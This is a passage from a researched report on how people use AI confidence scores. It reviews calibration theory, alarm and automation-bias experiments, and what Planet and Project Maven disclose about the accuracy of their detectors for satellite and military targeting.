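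*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect and shows when it makes assistance harmful. In the paper's model, people who make the mistake still benefit from an AI system whose information overlaps little with their own. With moderate overlap, a weak system makes their decisions worse than they would be without it. With high overlap, the best arrangement is always for either the human or the system to decide alone.

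A calibrated score may also be wrong for the detections the operator doubts, just as it can be for those in villages. Suppose 950 of 1,000 detections scored 0.95 are correct, and the operator doubts 100 of the 1,000. If the doubts are well founded, perhaps only 60 of those 100 are correct, and the operator should hold back from acting on them. If the doubts are worthless, 95 are correct. The detector is equally well calibrated in both cases, so telling them apart requires a record of how often doubted detections turn out to be correct.

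Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider yes-or-no classifications in which two parties each give calibrated probabilities and a fixed rule combines them. They prove that unless the rule essentially always defers to the same party, in some situations it is less accurate than the worse of the two. This is a worst-case result, so a particular team may still do well, especially if its members' judgements are independent or if it has data on how both relate to outcomes. The one safe exception is to let one party override the other when it is completely certain, not just very confident. For example, an operator who has just spoken by radio to the driver of the supposed launcher can safely veto the detection.

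Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study what a rational person can do without knowing how accurate an AI is. If the person knows that the AI is at least somewhat informative, and that its errors are unrelated to their own or tend to go the other way, they can always find a rule that beats ignoring it. If the errors tend to coincide, this is guaranteed only when the AI is accurate enough and the person inaccurate enough. Byun and Wilder found that the errors of human forecasters and language models tended to coincide. A drone operator who relies on a lookout on the ground could easily make the same errors as the detector, since the fog that degrades the drone's image also hides the road from the lookout.

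People's decisions can leave out much of the information that a system gives them. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment in which the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information that could have improved the decisions. People's decisions contained about 15% without the AI's predictions and about 30% with them.

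### Scores that fit the operator's own confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that a calibrated score can leave a sensible person unable to make the best decisions. They assume that the person follows a monotone rule, meaning that someone who acts at certain levels of confidence, their own and the classifier's, would also act if either were higher.

Consider an invented case in which an operator forms a view from informants and radio traffic before seeing the score. The table shows how many of 100 detections in each group are correct:

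| Operator's own confidence | Score 0.6 | Score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 90 |
| High | 90 | 70 |

The detector is calibrated, because 120 of the 200 detections scored 0.6 are correct, as are 160 of the 200 scored 0.8. The operator's confidence is also informative, since 60% of detections are correct when it is low and 80% when it is high. But only 70% are correct when the score and the operator's confidence are both high, perhaps because an opponent has built decoys with false radio traffic that fool both the detector and the informants.

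With B = 1 and C = 3, the threshold is 0.75, so the best policy is to act only in the two groups where 90 detections are correct. This gains 120 units. But an operator who acts on a score of 0.6 when confident is unlikely to hold back at 0.8. The best monotone rule is to act in every group except the one where both score and confidence are low, which gains 100. Following the score alone gains 40, so the operator's knowledge is still well worth using. An operator who had this table could follow the best policy, but operators do not normally have one, and few would guess that they should trust a detection less when the score and their own confidence are both high than when only one is.

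Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score aligned with a person's confidence if the chance that the answer is yes never falls when the score and the person's confidence each stay the same or rise. With perfect alignment, some monotone rule is always optimal. If the chance can fall by up to a small amount α, the best monotone rule loses at most α × (B + 1.5 × C) per decision. For a strike with B = 1 and C = 19, an α of 0.1 allows a loss of nearly 3 units, so the guarantee is weak when mistakes are serious.

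A developer can produce alignment by calibrating the score separately for each level of the operator's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the software would ask for the operator's view first and then display 0.30, 0.90, 0.90 or 0.70. This takes far more data. Collecting 384 labelled detections for each combination of four confidence levels and ten score levels would take about 15,000 in total. The method also requires an operator who has their own view to align the score with, and someone who knows only the score has none.

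Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked the theory against an existing set of 15,063 predictions by 471 people in four tasks, such as recognising a city from a photograph. People with AI advice did better than people without it in every task, but they beat the AI alone only in the city task, where alignment was best. The tasks differed in many other ways, and the two researchers advise caution.

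### The card game

*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later experiment that varied alignment within a single task. The researchers recruited 703 people for an online card game, 302 of them only to supply data for recalibrating the AI. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and stated how confident they were that it was red. The player then saw the AI's confidence and could change the guess.

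Three groups used the same AI, which was perfectly calibrated by design. At each AI confidence level, half of the piles held more red cards than that level implied and half held fewer. In the least aligned group, the software chose the visible cards so that players tended to feel less sure of red when the pile held more red cards. In another group it chose them at random, and in the third it chose them so that players tended to feel more sure of red when the pile held more.

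When a player's first guess was not the best one, the AI helped more in the two better-aligned groups, where the share of players who ended with the best guess was at least 0.15 higher than in the least aligned group. When the first guess was the best, the share who kept it was 0.01 to 0.02 lower in those two groups. Calibration doesn't explain the difference. In their preprint, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez report that the least aligned group had the lowest measured expected calibration error, at 0.036, compared with 0.055 and 0.090 for the other two.

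A fourth group saw the same kinds of cards as the least aligned group, but with the AI's confidence recalibrated for each level of player confidence. This cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but improved the players' final guesses by only about 0.02. Recalibration, the available remedy, therefore had a small effect. The large effect came from changing what the players saw, which nobody can do for an operator in the field. Unlike an operator without the image, the players could also see about a third of the underlying data.

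### Learning what a score means

In principle, experience could replace a test report. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how alignment affects the speed of learning. With four levels of personal confidence and ten levels of score, someone who assumes nothing has to learn the right choice for 40 combinations. If alignment is perfect, they need to learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence, because acting is always right when the score is above the cut-off.

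Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this by running learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that assumed the chance of a yes rises with the score made fewer serious mistakes than one that learned each combination separately, except on a task of guessing incomes from census data, where the assumption failed badly. No people did the learning in these tests. The theory also assumes that the AI never changes and that the learner finds out the truth after every decision, even a decision not to act.

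An operator who never finds out which detections were correct cannot learn how accurate the scores are, however many markers they see. Two detectors could produce identical streams of markers even though detections scored 0.95 are correct 95% of the time with one and 80% of the time with the other. The markers are equally likely under both, so by Bayes' rule, seeing them does not change the probability the operator assigns to each detector.

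An operator who learned whether each detection was correct could soon tell the two detectors apart. A wrong detection is four times as likely with the worse detector (20% against 5%). A correct one is only about 1.2 times as likely with the better detector, so it takes ten correct detections in a row to favour it by 5.6 to 1.

Feedback on outcomes may not be enough for people to learn well. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites earlier findings that it does not improve the calibration of people's own judgements. In the paper's experiment, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer, and practised with an AI that was 94% accurate. Some saw the AI's original, overly cautious probabilities, and others saw well-calibrated ones. Afterwards, without the AI, only those who had seen the overly cautious probabilities were better calibrated. The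 experiment concerned people's confidence in their own answers, so it does not show how well they would learn to interpret a detector's score.

The outcomes an operator hears about may also be unrepresentative. Someone who acts only on scores of 0.95 or more, and hears only about those cases, never learns how often detections scored 0.80 are correct. Some mistakes may also go unreported. If 20 of 100 strikes hit the wrong object but only five of those mistakes are reported, the success rate will appear to be 95% instead of 80%, and a score of 0.95 will seem accurate.

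## How people respond to scores they cannot verify

An operator who has only a score does best by following a fixed rule, but people seldom do. Some accept whatever the machine reports, which researchers call automation bias. They may act on a wrong detection, or overlook an object because the detector reported nothing. Others ignore output that would have helped them, which is called disuse or algorithm aversion. Whether people can look at the underlying data strongly affects which mistake they make.

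### Alarms with and without a cross-check

The most direct evidence comes from studies of alarms, which are like detectors that show markers without scores. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with a total of 256 students. Each student played the operator of a simulated chemical plant, where an automatic system inspected containers and showed a red light for a faulty one or a green light for a good one. The student could send the container for rework or let it pass. They also did subtractions to order chemicals at the same time, earning points for both tasks.

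The system caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones in every condition. The researchers changed only how common faulty containers were, from 5% to 81%, so the precision of the alarms (the share of red lights that were correct) was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Each student worked at one of these levels. The students practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the system's true record, so they knew more about it than many operators know about a detector.

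In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. They lost the same number of points for either kind of mistake, so the best policy was to rework every flagged container if precision was above 50% and none if it was below. At 70% and 90% precision, 16 of the 21 students responded to nearly every alarm. At the three lower levels, 16 of 35 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Another 16 responded to some alarms, and three responded to nearly all.

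Responding to only some alarms was less accurate than ignoring them all. When 30% of alarms were true, the five students who did this responded to 47% of alarms on average. They could not tell true alarms from false ones, so they could expect to be right about 51% of the time (0.47 × 0.30 + 0.53 × 0.70). They would have been right 70% of the time if they had ignored every alarm. Manzey and colleagues think these students were reluctant to simply ignore alarms.

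In the second experiment, 80 students could open a heat image of the container, which always showed whether the alarm was right. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, students checked nearly all of them. The table compares their results with the best that anyone could expect without checking:

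| Precision of the alarms | Best expected result without checking | Result with optional checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% correct | 98% correct |
| 30% | 70% correct | 95% correct |
| 70% | 70% correct | 82% correct |
| 90% | 90% correct | 87% correct |

Students made more correct decisions with the least reliable alarms than with the most reliable ones, because they checked the unreliable alarms but accepted many of the reliable ones unchecked. At 90% precision, they did slightly worse than someone who obeyed every alarm. Since a check always gave the right answer, they must have ignored some true alarms without checking them.

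The students worked harder to avoid ignoring a true alarm than to avoid acting on a false one, although the penalties were equal. That habit favours safety in a chemical plant. But an operator deciding on a strike who accepts high-scoring markers unchecked is more likely to act on a false detection, which may be the worst possible mistake.

Checking also took time from the other task. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were correct, students completed about 61 chemical orders per 100 containers, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. The points on offer allow a rough estimate of when checking was worthwhile. At 10% precision, 100 containers set off about 42 alarms. Checking them gave about three more correct decisions than ignoring them all, which earned about 13 points, but students lost 21 points by completing 14 fewer orders. At 50% precision, there were about 53 alarms,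 and checking gave about 20 more correct decisions than any policy without checking, which earned nearly 80 points. These figures are approximate because the two experiments recruited separate groups and the second offered a larger maximum bonus.

The third experiment lengthened each check to about 14 seconds, which reduced checking only slightly. Only three of its 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. The fourth experiment kept the eight-second check but gave another 60 students a third task, which had a larger effect. They ignored most alarms when precision was 10% and accepted most without checking when it was 70%. An operator who can open the image but has too much else to do may therefore behave much like one who cannot open it.

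### Trusting a detector that reports nothing

Green lights correspond to the parts of an operator's map without markers. In the second experiment, students checked almost no green lights when 98% of the green lights were right, but about 40% when 93% were right. In the fourth experiment, with the extra task, students checked only about 9% of green lights when 93% were right. Few map displays let operators check an empty area in an equivalent way.

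People can keep trusting the absence of an alarm for too long. In one group of the first experiment, faulty containers were so common that green lights were wrong 59% of the time, and the best policy was to rework every container, whatever the light showed. Only two of the ten students in that group came close to doing so. An operator in an area full of camouflaged vehicles could make the same mistake and, unlike the students, would probably not know how often the detector misses things.

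### Learning from the score alone

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) studied a situation closer to that of an operator who has a score but no image. Their 200 participants watched moving coloured dots for one second. An AI then gave its answer for which colour had the most dots, along with a confidence score, and participants judged whether the AI was right. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so only the score could help. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned after each of the 50 rounds whether their judgement had been correct.

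The researchers gave each of four groups a different kind of score. The best cut-off for believing the AI was 0.50 in the standard group, 0.75 where the scores were too high and 0.25 where they were too low. In the last group the scores ran backwards, so a low score meant that the AI was probably right. An ideal observer would have judged correctly 97% of the time. The participants' results were:

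| Type of score | Correct in rounds 1–10 | Correct in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People who saw inflated scores at first believed 62% of the AI's wrong answers, but only 19% by the end. Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of the score

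Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to changes in the score. Platt scaling has the same form, but developers fit its two numbers to labelled data, whereas these participants adjusted b and w from experience. With the average values for the group that saw inflated scores, a score of 0.60 gave a perceived chance of being right of roughly 70% at the start and roughly one-third by the end.

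People had much more trouble with reversed scores. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of people in that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. A detector's scores could be reversed for some objects, for example if decoys look more like textbook vehicles than camouflaged vehicles do. An operator who expects detections with higher scores to be more reliable may take a long time to notice, even with good feedback.

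The task was also unusually easy to learn from. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, the AI never changed, and participants saw the correct answer within seconds. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when people see the correct answer late or never.

People's stated trust in a system may not predict how they will use it. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, report on what appear to be the same 56 students as in the first alarm experiment. How often students responded to alarms depended on how reliable they thought the alarms were, and their trust ratings did not explain this link. Students trusted the alarms least at 50% precision and more at 10%, perhaps because an alarm that is wrong nine times in ten is predictable. Even after practicing on 100 containers with feedback,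 students overestimated the reliability of the worst alarms and underestimated that of the best.

### Miscalibrated scores without feedback

People who get no feedback mostly accept scores as accurate. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

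After ten practice photographs without feedback, the researchers asked whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed the problem, as did 29% of those with the underconfident one. Most of the others thought the confidence was about right. Over the next 30 photographs the groups did as follows:

| Average confidence of the AI | Misuse rate (following wrong advice) | Disuse rate (rejecting correct advice) | Gain in accuracy |
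|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

Scores that were ten points too high or too low removed about 40% of the benefit of having the AI, although its answers were equally accurate in all groups.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback on the ten practice photographs. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. With the overconfident AI, the misuse rate fell from 41% to 32%, but the disuse rate rose from 73% to 80%, as people lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence. Accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly different from the 7.2-point gain without the warning.

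The warning may have been too vague to help. It gave only the direction of the error, and its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Ten practice photographs were too few to correct that impression, because an accuracy of 70% measured on ten cases has a margin of error of about 28 points. A supplier who tells operators that "the scores run high" could cause the same overreaction. Showing 0.70 on the screen instead of 0.80 would make a warning unnecessary.

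The people in this study could see the photographs, so it does not test what happens when an operator cannot see the data. Without the AI, people identified about 65% of the photographs correctly, nearly as many as the AI did, so someone who rejected its advice could fall back on a reasonable answer of their own. An operator who rejects a marker without seeing the image may have no other answer, so disuse could do more harm. Overconfidence could too, because the operator could not check a wrong label against the image.

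"Well calibrated" in this study meant only that average confidence matched average accuracy. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points around that average. The results therefore show the effect of raising or lowering all the scores, but not how well people use scores that match accuracy at every confidence level.

### Which reliability figures help

Telling people how reliable a system is can help, but it matters which measure of reliability they are given. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) asked 60 people to keep a simulated swarm of drones level while looking for a person in the drones' photographs. An imperfect detector announced "Danger" when it found someone. Participants could look at the photographs only by leaving the steering display, and each switch took half a second.

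The researchers told one group of participants how often the detector was right overall. A second group learned its predictive values, which are how often someone was there when it reported a person (its precision) and how often nobody was there when it stayed silent. A third group learned how often it reported a person when someone was there (its hit rate, or recall) and how often it stayed silent when nobody was. The first two groups relied on the detector more appropriately and scored higher than the third.

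Du and colleagues attribute the difference to how directly people can use each figure. An airport guard who knows the precision of a scanner's alarms can use it immediately, while one who knows only the hit rate has to combine it with the base rate, which people find difficult. If a supplier says that a detector "finds 95% of vehicles", operators are therefore likely to misread that figure as the chance that a marker is correct.

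Earlier military studies, as Du and colleagues describe them, mostly fit this pattern. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested a combat-identification aid that was always right when it labelled a soldier "friendly", but whose other label, "unknown", could mean a friendly, hostile or neutral soldier. Half of the participants learned how predictive the aid's response was, and this improved their trust and reliance. In a follow-up, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared ways of showing the same information. People relied on the aid more appropriately, and told friend from foe better, when the reliability and identification displays were integrated than when they were separate. A random mesh pattern also worked better than a pie chart.

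Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) tested people on a task with four drones whose software labelled targets as friend or enemy. Participants who knew how often the labels were right chose better strategies and performed better. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), however, gave people only a hit rate and found no evidence of a benefit. Fletcher, Bartlett and colleagues (2017) also found no overall improvement when they drew rings around simulated sonar echoes to show how likely each was to be a target. That result is surprising, because a probability for each echo should be the most useful kind of figure.

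Telling people how often a system is wrong can increase their trust in it. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System*, Knocton studied people searching for underwater mines with a detector that raised many false alarms. Participants who knew its false alarm rate trusted it more and were more consistent in how readily they reported a mine. Without that figure, their readiness to report changed with the number of false alarms. Greater consistency should make an operator's decisions easier to predict, though it doesn't necessarily mean finding more mines.

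Graded alarms can help even when nobody can check the data. Suppose 100 alarms include 30 real ones. If they all look the same, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best policy is to ignore them all, which gives 70 correct decisions. Suppose instead that the system labels 30 of them "warnings", of which 24 are real, and 70 of them "cautions", of which six are real. Acting on warnings and ignoring cautions gives 24 + 64 = 88 correct decisions. Manzey and colleagues cite evidence that such alarms improve decisions significantly when people have no other source of information. Confidence scores are more finely graded than these alarms, but they work the same way, which is a good argument for showing them, provided higher scores mean fewer mistakes.

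Some researchers have proposed adjusting an AI's confidence scores to suit its users, even if that makes the scores less accurate. This could work if people predictably give the AI too little weight. For example, suppose acting is worthwhile above a confidence of 0.75, but a cautious operator acts only above 0.90. Displaying 0.92 for a detection that has an 80% chance of being correct would lead this operator to the better decision. But another operator, who took the number literally and needed 0.90 for a more dangerous action, would act when they should not. Li and colleagues warn that such adjustments could manipulate people into harmful choices. An operator who cannot see the data would also be unlikely to notice the adjustment.

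### How a score affects people's own confidence

An operator's own judgement is most useful if it is independent of the detector's, but seeing the detector's scores may change how confident the operator feels. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was about 80%. Participants were right 64% of the time on their own.

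During the middle stage, participants' confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's, even though they stated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer to each case. Their accuracy did not change significantly. Some of the shift remained after they stopped working with the AI. The shift was smaller among participants who received feedback after every case, and by the last stage their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. Every group worked with the AI in the middle stage, so practice alone could explain part of the change.

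Seeing high scores for months may make an operator feel more certain in general, which is a problem for methods that combine a detector's score with the operator's confidence. The operator's "I'm fairly sure too" would then add less evidence than it seems to. Developers who recalibrate scores for each level of operator confidence would also have to repeat the work as that confidence drifts.

High scores can also make people more certain of the decisions they reach with the AI's help. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' average confidence in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, was about 5.9 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was less certain. The difference is small, but it means that when a commander asks an operator "are you sure?", the answer may partly repeat the detector's score.

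Showing people evidence instead of verdicts seems to prevent some overreliance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people judged whether AI-written sentences were true. People did not rely too much on the assistant when it provided only search results and selected evidence, but they did when it added its own verdict and confidence. An operator who receives "vehicle, 0.87" without the image has a verdict and a confidence score but no evidence.

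### Why the results conflict

The dot experiment suggests that people can correct for inflated scores, while the city experiment suggests that they rarely notice the inflation. Feedback probably explains most of the difference, since the dot participants were told the correct answer 50 times and the people in the first city experiment never were. The dot participants also had only the score to attend to, and their scores were far more informative. People in the city task could compare the AI's answers with their own, but their own answers were wrong about a third of the time, so this was a poor substitute for knowing the correct ones.

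Access to the data can change how people use a score. When they can check the data, a score or reliability figure mainly helps them decide where to look, and a poor figure may do little harm if they check anyway. Without access, they have to base the decision on the score. A high workload can remove the advantage of access, as it did in the fourth alarm experiment. A finding that people "trust the score appropriately" therefore means little unless the researchers also report what else the participants could see, whether they learned the outcomes, and how busy they were.

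Whether it makes sense to ignore an unreliable alarm also depends on how serious each kind of error is. The alarm experiments penalized misses and false alarms equally, which made ignoring unreliable alarms sensible. Where a miss would be disastrous, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm. Their example is the collision warning in airliners, to which pilots must normally respond. That rule suits an action that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as a change of altitude, but it would be a terrible rule for opening fire on every marker.

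### Students, cadets and trained operators

Few experiments have tested military personnel. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. Participants gave a first answer, received advice they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little background relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more likely to over-rely on a detector, but the study compared people with different backgrounds, so it cannot show how training would affect any one of them.

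Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and compared its wings and tail with a guide. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, an estimated 8% of cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI, compared with 18% of the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

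Military training is one possible explanation. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% correct in practice, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. Statistically adjusting for practice accuracy may not have removed its whole effect. In addition, the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure probably overstates their aversion to AI advice. The public group's 702 members had five easy rounds each, and about 45% of all rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 1,580 trials. The reported total of 1,592 is close to this, so it seems to include trials in which the person already agreed with the AI. Someone who kept an initially correct answer would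 then count as having rejected correct advice.

Neither aircraft study showed a confidence score. "High confidence" advice came from a source described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and "low confidence" advice from one described as still being tested. Although the advice was right or wrong at random, whatever the description said, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and test results are a good reason to trust a real system. But the cadets could not verify the claim about testing, and an operator who reads "validated" beside a score could respond the same way.

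It is hard to predict from these experiments how trained staff would behave. Reworking a container or changing an answer took only a click and harmed nobody, and Manzey and colleagues suspect that this made their students quicker to obey reliable alarms. Li and colleagues suggest that people may be more cautious when the stakes are high, as in medicine or war. Real operators may recognise patterns that students miss, such as a marker in the middle of a lake. But they may also be tired, under fire or afraid of delaying an attack, which could make them more likely to accept the score.

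Short experiments also cannot reproduce long experience with a system that is nearly always right. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues quote found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. A student who sees 50 or 200 cases, many of them wrong, has good reason to stay alert. An operator might approve thousands of correct markers over several months before meeting the first serious mistake. An hour-long session cannot show whether that operator would still be looking for it.

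Kahn and colleagues also point out that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from senior decisions, not individual bias. They suggest testing teams, non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers. For detector scores, the most useful experiment would randomly give some trained operators the image and others only the score, and vary their workload and whether they learn the outcomes.

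## What is tested and disclosed about systems in use

In the alarm experiments, students learned the system's true record before they began. Users of a real detector depend on what its supplier discloses. Planet's documentation for its ship detector is public, but the US military has published very little about the accuracy of Project Maven.

### Planet's ship detections

The standard version of Planet's ship detection product gives each detected vessel's outline, the time, an estimated length, width and heading, and a confidence score, but no image. Planet recommends this version to customers who already have other maritime data or imagery, and sells the images with its more expensive versions.

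The software gives every pixel of a satellite image a probability of belonging to a vessel. It then draws a box around each likely vessel and calculates a confidence score for it, though Planet does not explain how the software turns the pixel probabilities into that score.

Planet trained the detector on 80% of a large set of hand-labelled images and tested it on the other 20%. Precision was 0.89 and recall was 0.84, so about 11 of every 100 reported vessels were something else, and the detector missed about 16 of every 100 real ones. These figures cover only open water and vessels longer than 25 metres. Planet gives none for harbours or smaller boats.

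The specification does not include a reliability diagram, a calibration error or precision figures for separate score levels. Planet tells customers on a help page that the score indicates how likely a detection is to be a true positive. The page gives no test results to support this description, which most readers would take to mean that the scores are calibrated.

The overall precision of 0.89 cannot fill this gap. Suppose that 890 of 1,000 detections are correct and that 100 of the 1,000 score about 0.72, close to the 0.718 in Planet's sample record. All three of these invented detectors would have the same published precision:

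| Scores near 0.72 are | Correct among the 100 near 0.72 | Correct among the other 900 | Overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| About right | 72 | 818 | 0.89 |
| Too high | 50 | 840 | 0.89 |
| Too low | 95 | 795 | 0.89 |

A customer could average the scores in their own feed and compare the result with 0.89. If the average were 0.75, the scores might be too low, or the customer's waters might contain more things that look like ships. Either way, the comparison would not show what 0.718 means.

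Planet's published precision is one average across vessels of different sizes and images taken in different conditions. The vessel in the sample record is about 27 metres long and 8 metres wide, just above the 25-metre limit, and covers roughly nine pixels by three at 3 metres per pixel. The average also includes ships many times that length, which are presumably much easier to recognise. The sample image was 21% cloud. Planet's labelled images come from different oceans, seasons and times of day, which makes the test broader than many, but a customer cannot see the precision for small vessels under partial cloud. Planet also does not give the number of vessels in the test, which a customer would need to work out a margin of error.

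### What the October 2026 format lets a buyer check

On 2 October 2026, Planet changed the information that comes with each detection. Some of the fields it removed would have helped a customer to test the scores:

| Information | Since October 2026 | What a buyer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Removed | Keep a separate record of right and wrong detections for each version |
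| Image-quality category | Removed | See whether mistakes are more common in poor images |
| Height and direction of the sun | Removed | See whether glare on the water causes mistakes |
| Cloud cover | Kept, on a new scale | Compare results in clear and cloudy images |
| Metres per pixel | Kept | Compare results at different levels of detail |
| Identifier of the source image | Kept | Find the exact image, or ask someone with access to open it |

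The missing sun angles matter little, because anyone can calculate the sun's position from the detection's time and place. Cloud cover and pixel size partly make up for the missing quality category. Nothing makes up for the missing model version, so a port authority that has kept its own record of right and wrong detections may not notice when a new model makes that record out of date.

Each record includes a code that Planet's software computes from the source image, the model version, the score and the outline. A new model would change this code, but so would a slightly different score or outline, and a customer cannot extract the version from it. If two runs on the same image gave the same score and outline but different codes, the customer could conclude that the version had changed, but a new model will rarely reproduce that score and outline exactly. Planet may announce its updates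 in other ways, but a customer can no longer sort old detections by version from the records alone.

The image identifier is the most useful remaining field. A customer without images can pass it to a colleague or an ally who has them, and that person can check the right picture without searching by time and place. People can also use it to settle a disagreement about a detection months later.

A change outside the detector can affect what an operator sees. Planet now reports cloud cover on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1. A program that keeps only detections with cloud cover below 0.2 used to accept images with up to 20% cloud, but now rejects any with more than 0.2%. This could empty much of the map even though the ships are still there. Planet documents the change and tells customers to update such filters.

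### What Maven's users see

Users of Maven Smart System often have an image. According to CSIS, a user can work on one screen to select a target the software has detected, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result. CSIS describes the analysts' review of the software's labels as quick and straightforward.

A quick review may not be a careful one. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews Katrina Manson's book on Maven and quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An analyst's review adds evidence to the score only if the analyst studies the image instead of accepting every label. The share of labels that analysts reject would help show whether they do this. Neither CSIS nor Kraus reports that share or says whether the yellow box around a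 detection comes with a confidence score.

Many people who use a detection did not review it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces and analyses imagery for the US military, took over Maven's image analysis in 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven's detections as feeding into multiple other platforms. The agency's deputy director told Congress in March 2026 that the programme produces millions of detections, has more than 30,000 active users and incorporates over 40 tools from the armed services and regional commands (Markham (2026), in *National Security Space Programs*). Public descriptions do not show whether the score, the model version or the result of an analyst's review stays with a detection when it moves between tools.

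The targets that the United States passed to Ukraine give some idea of what a distant recipient gets. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps sent 267 of these "points of interest" on its busiest day. According to Kraus, they often included an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. Kraus does not list a confidence score, so the Ukrainians may have had even less information than the operator who sees "vehicle, 0.87". The imprecise location may have encouraged them to check the target themselves before firing.

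Detections can also reach people through a language model. CSIS describes a Palantir example in which detections from another company's software entered Maven and an AI assistant analysed them to answer questions in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. Unless the assistant reports the scores, a commander who reads "vehicle activity near the bridge has doubled" cannot tell whether the claim is based on detections scored 0.95 or 0.55.

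### Reported error rates

Most of what the public knows about Maven's accuracy comes from summaries of Manson's book. The software was first used in operations in Somalia at the end of 2017. Kraus reports that special forces there found it useless and disconnected it. With help from a contractor, they later found that it could sometimes spot people and vehicles, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

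Manson also gives lower figures. The first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarises an article in The Intercept that cites Manson's book. The Intercept does not apply these figures to Somalia. "Detection accuracy" could mean precision or recall, and an operator would need to know which. If it means precision, more than nine in ten markers were at times false, whereas if it means recall, most objects had no marker, though the markers that did appear might have been fairly reliable.

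In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson described the same weakness without giving percentages. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the software was not adapted to the country, snow or tanks. The team gathered more satellite images, including some of the column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. The software then began to find things. Manson also reports that algorithms meant to recognise Chinese destroyers from a drone worked only some of the time.

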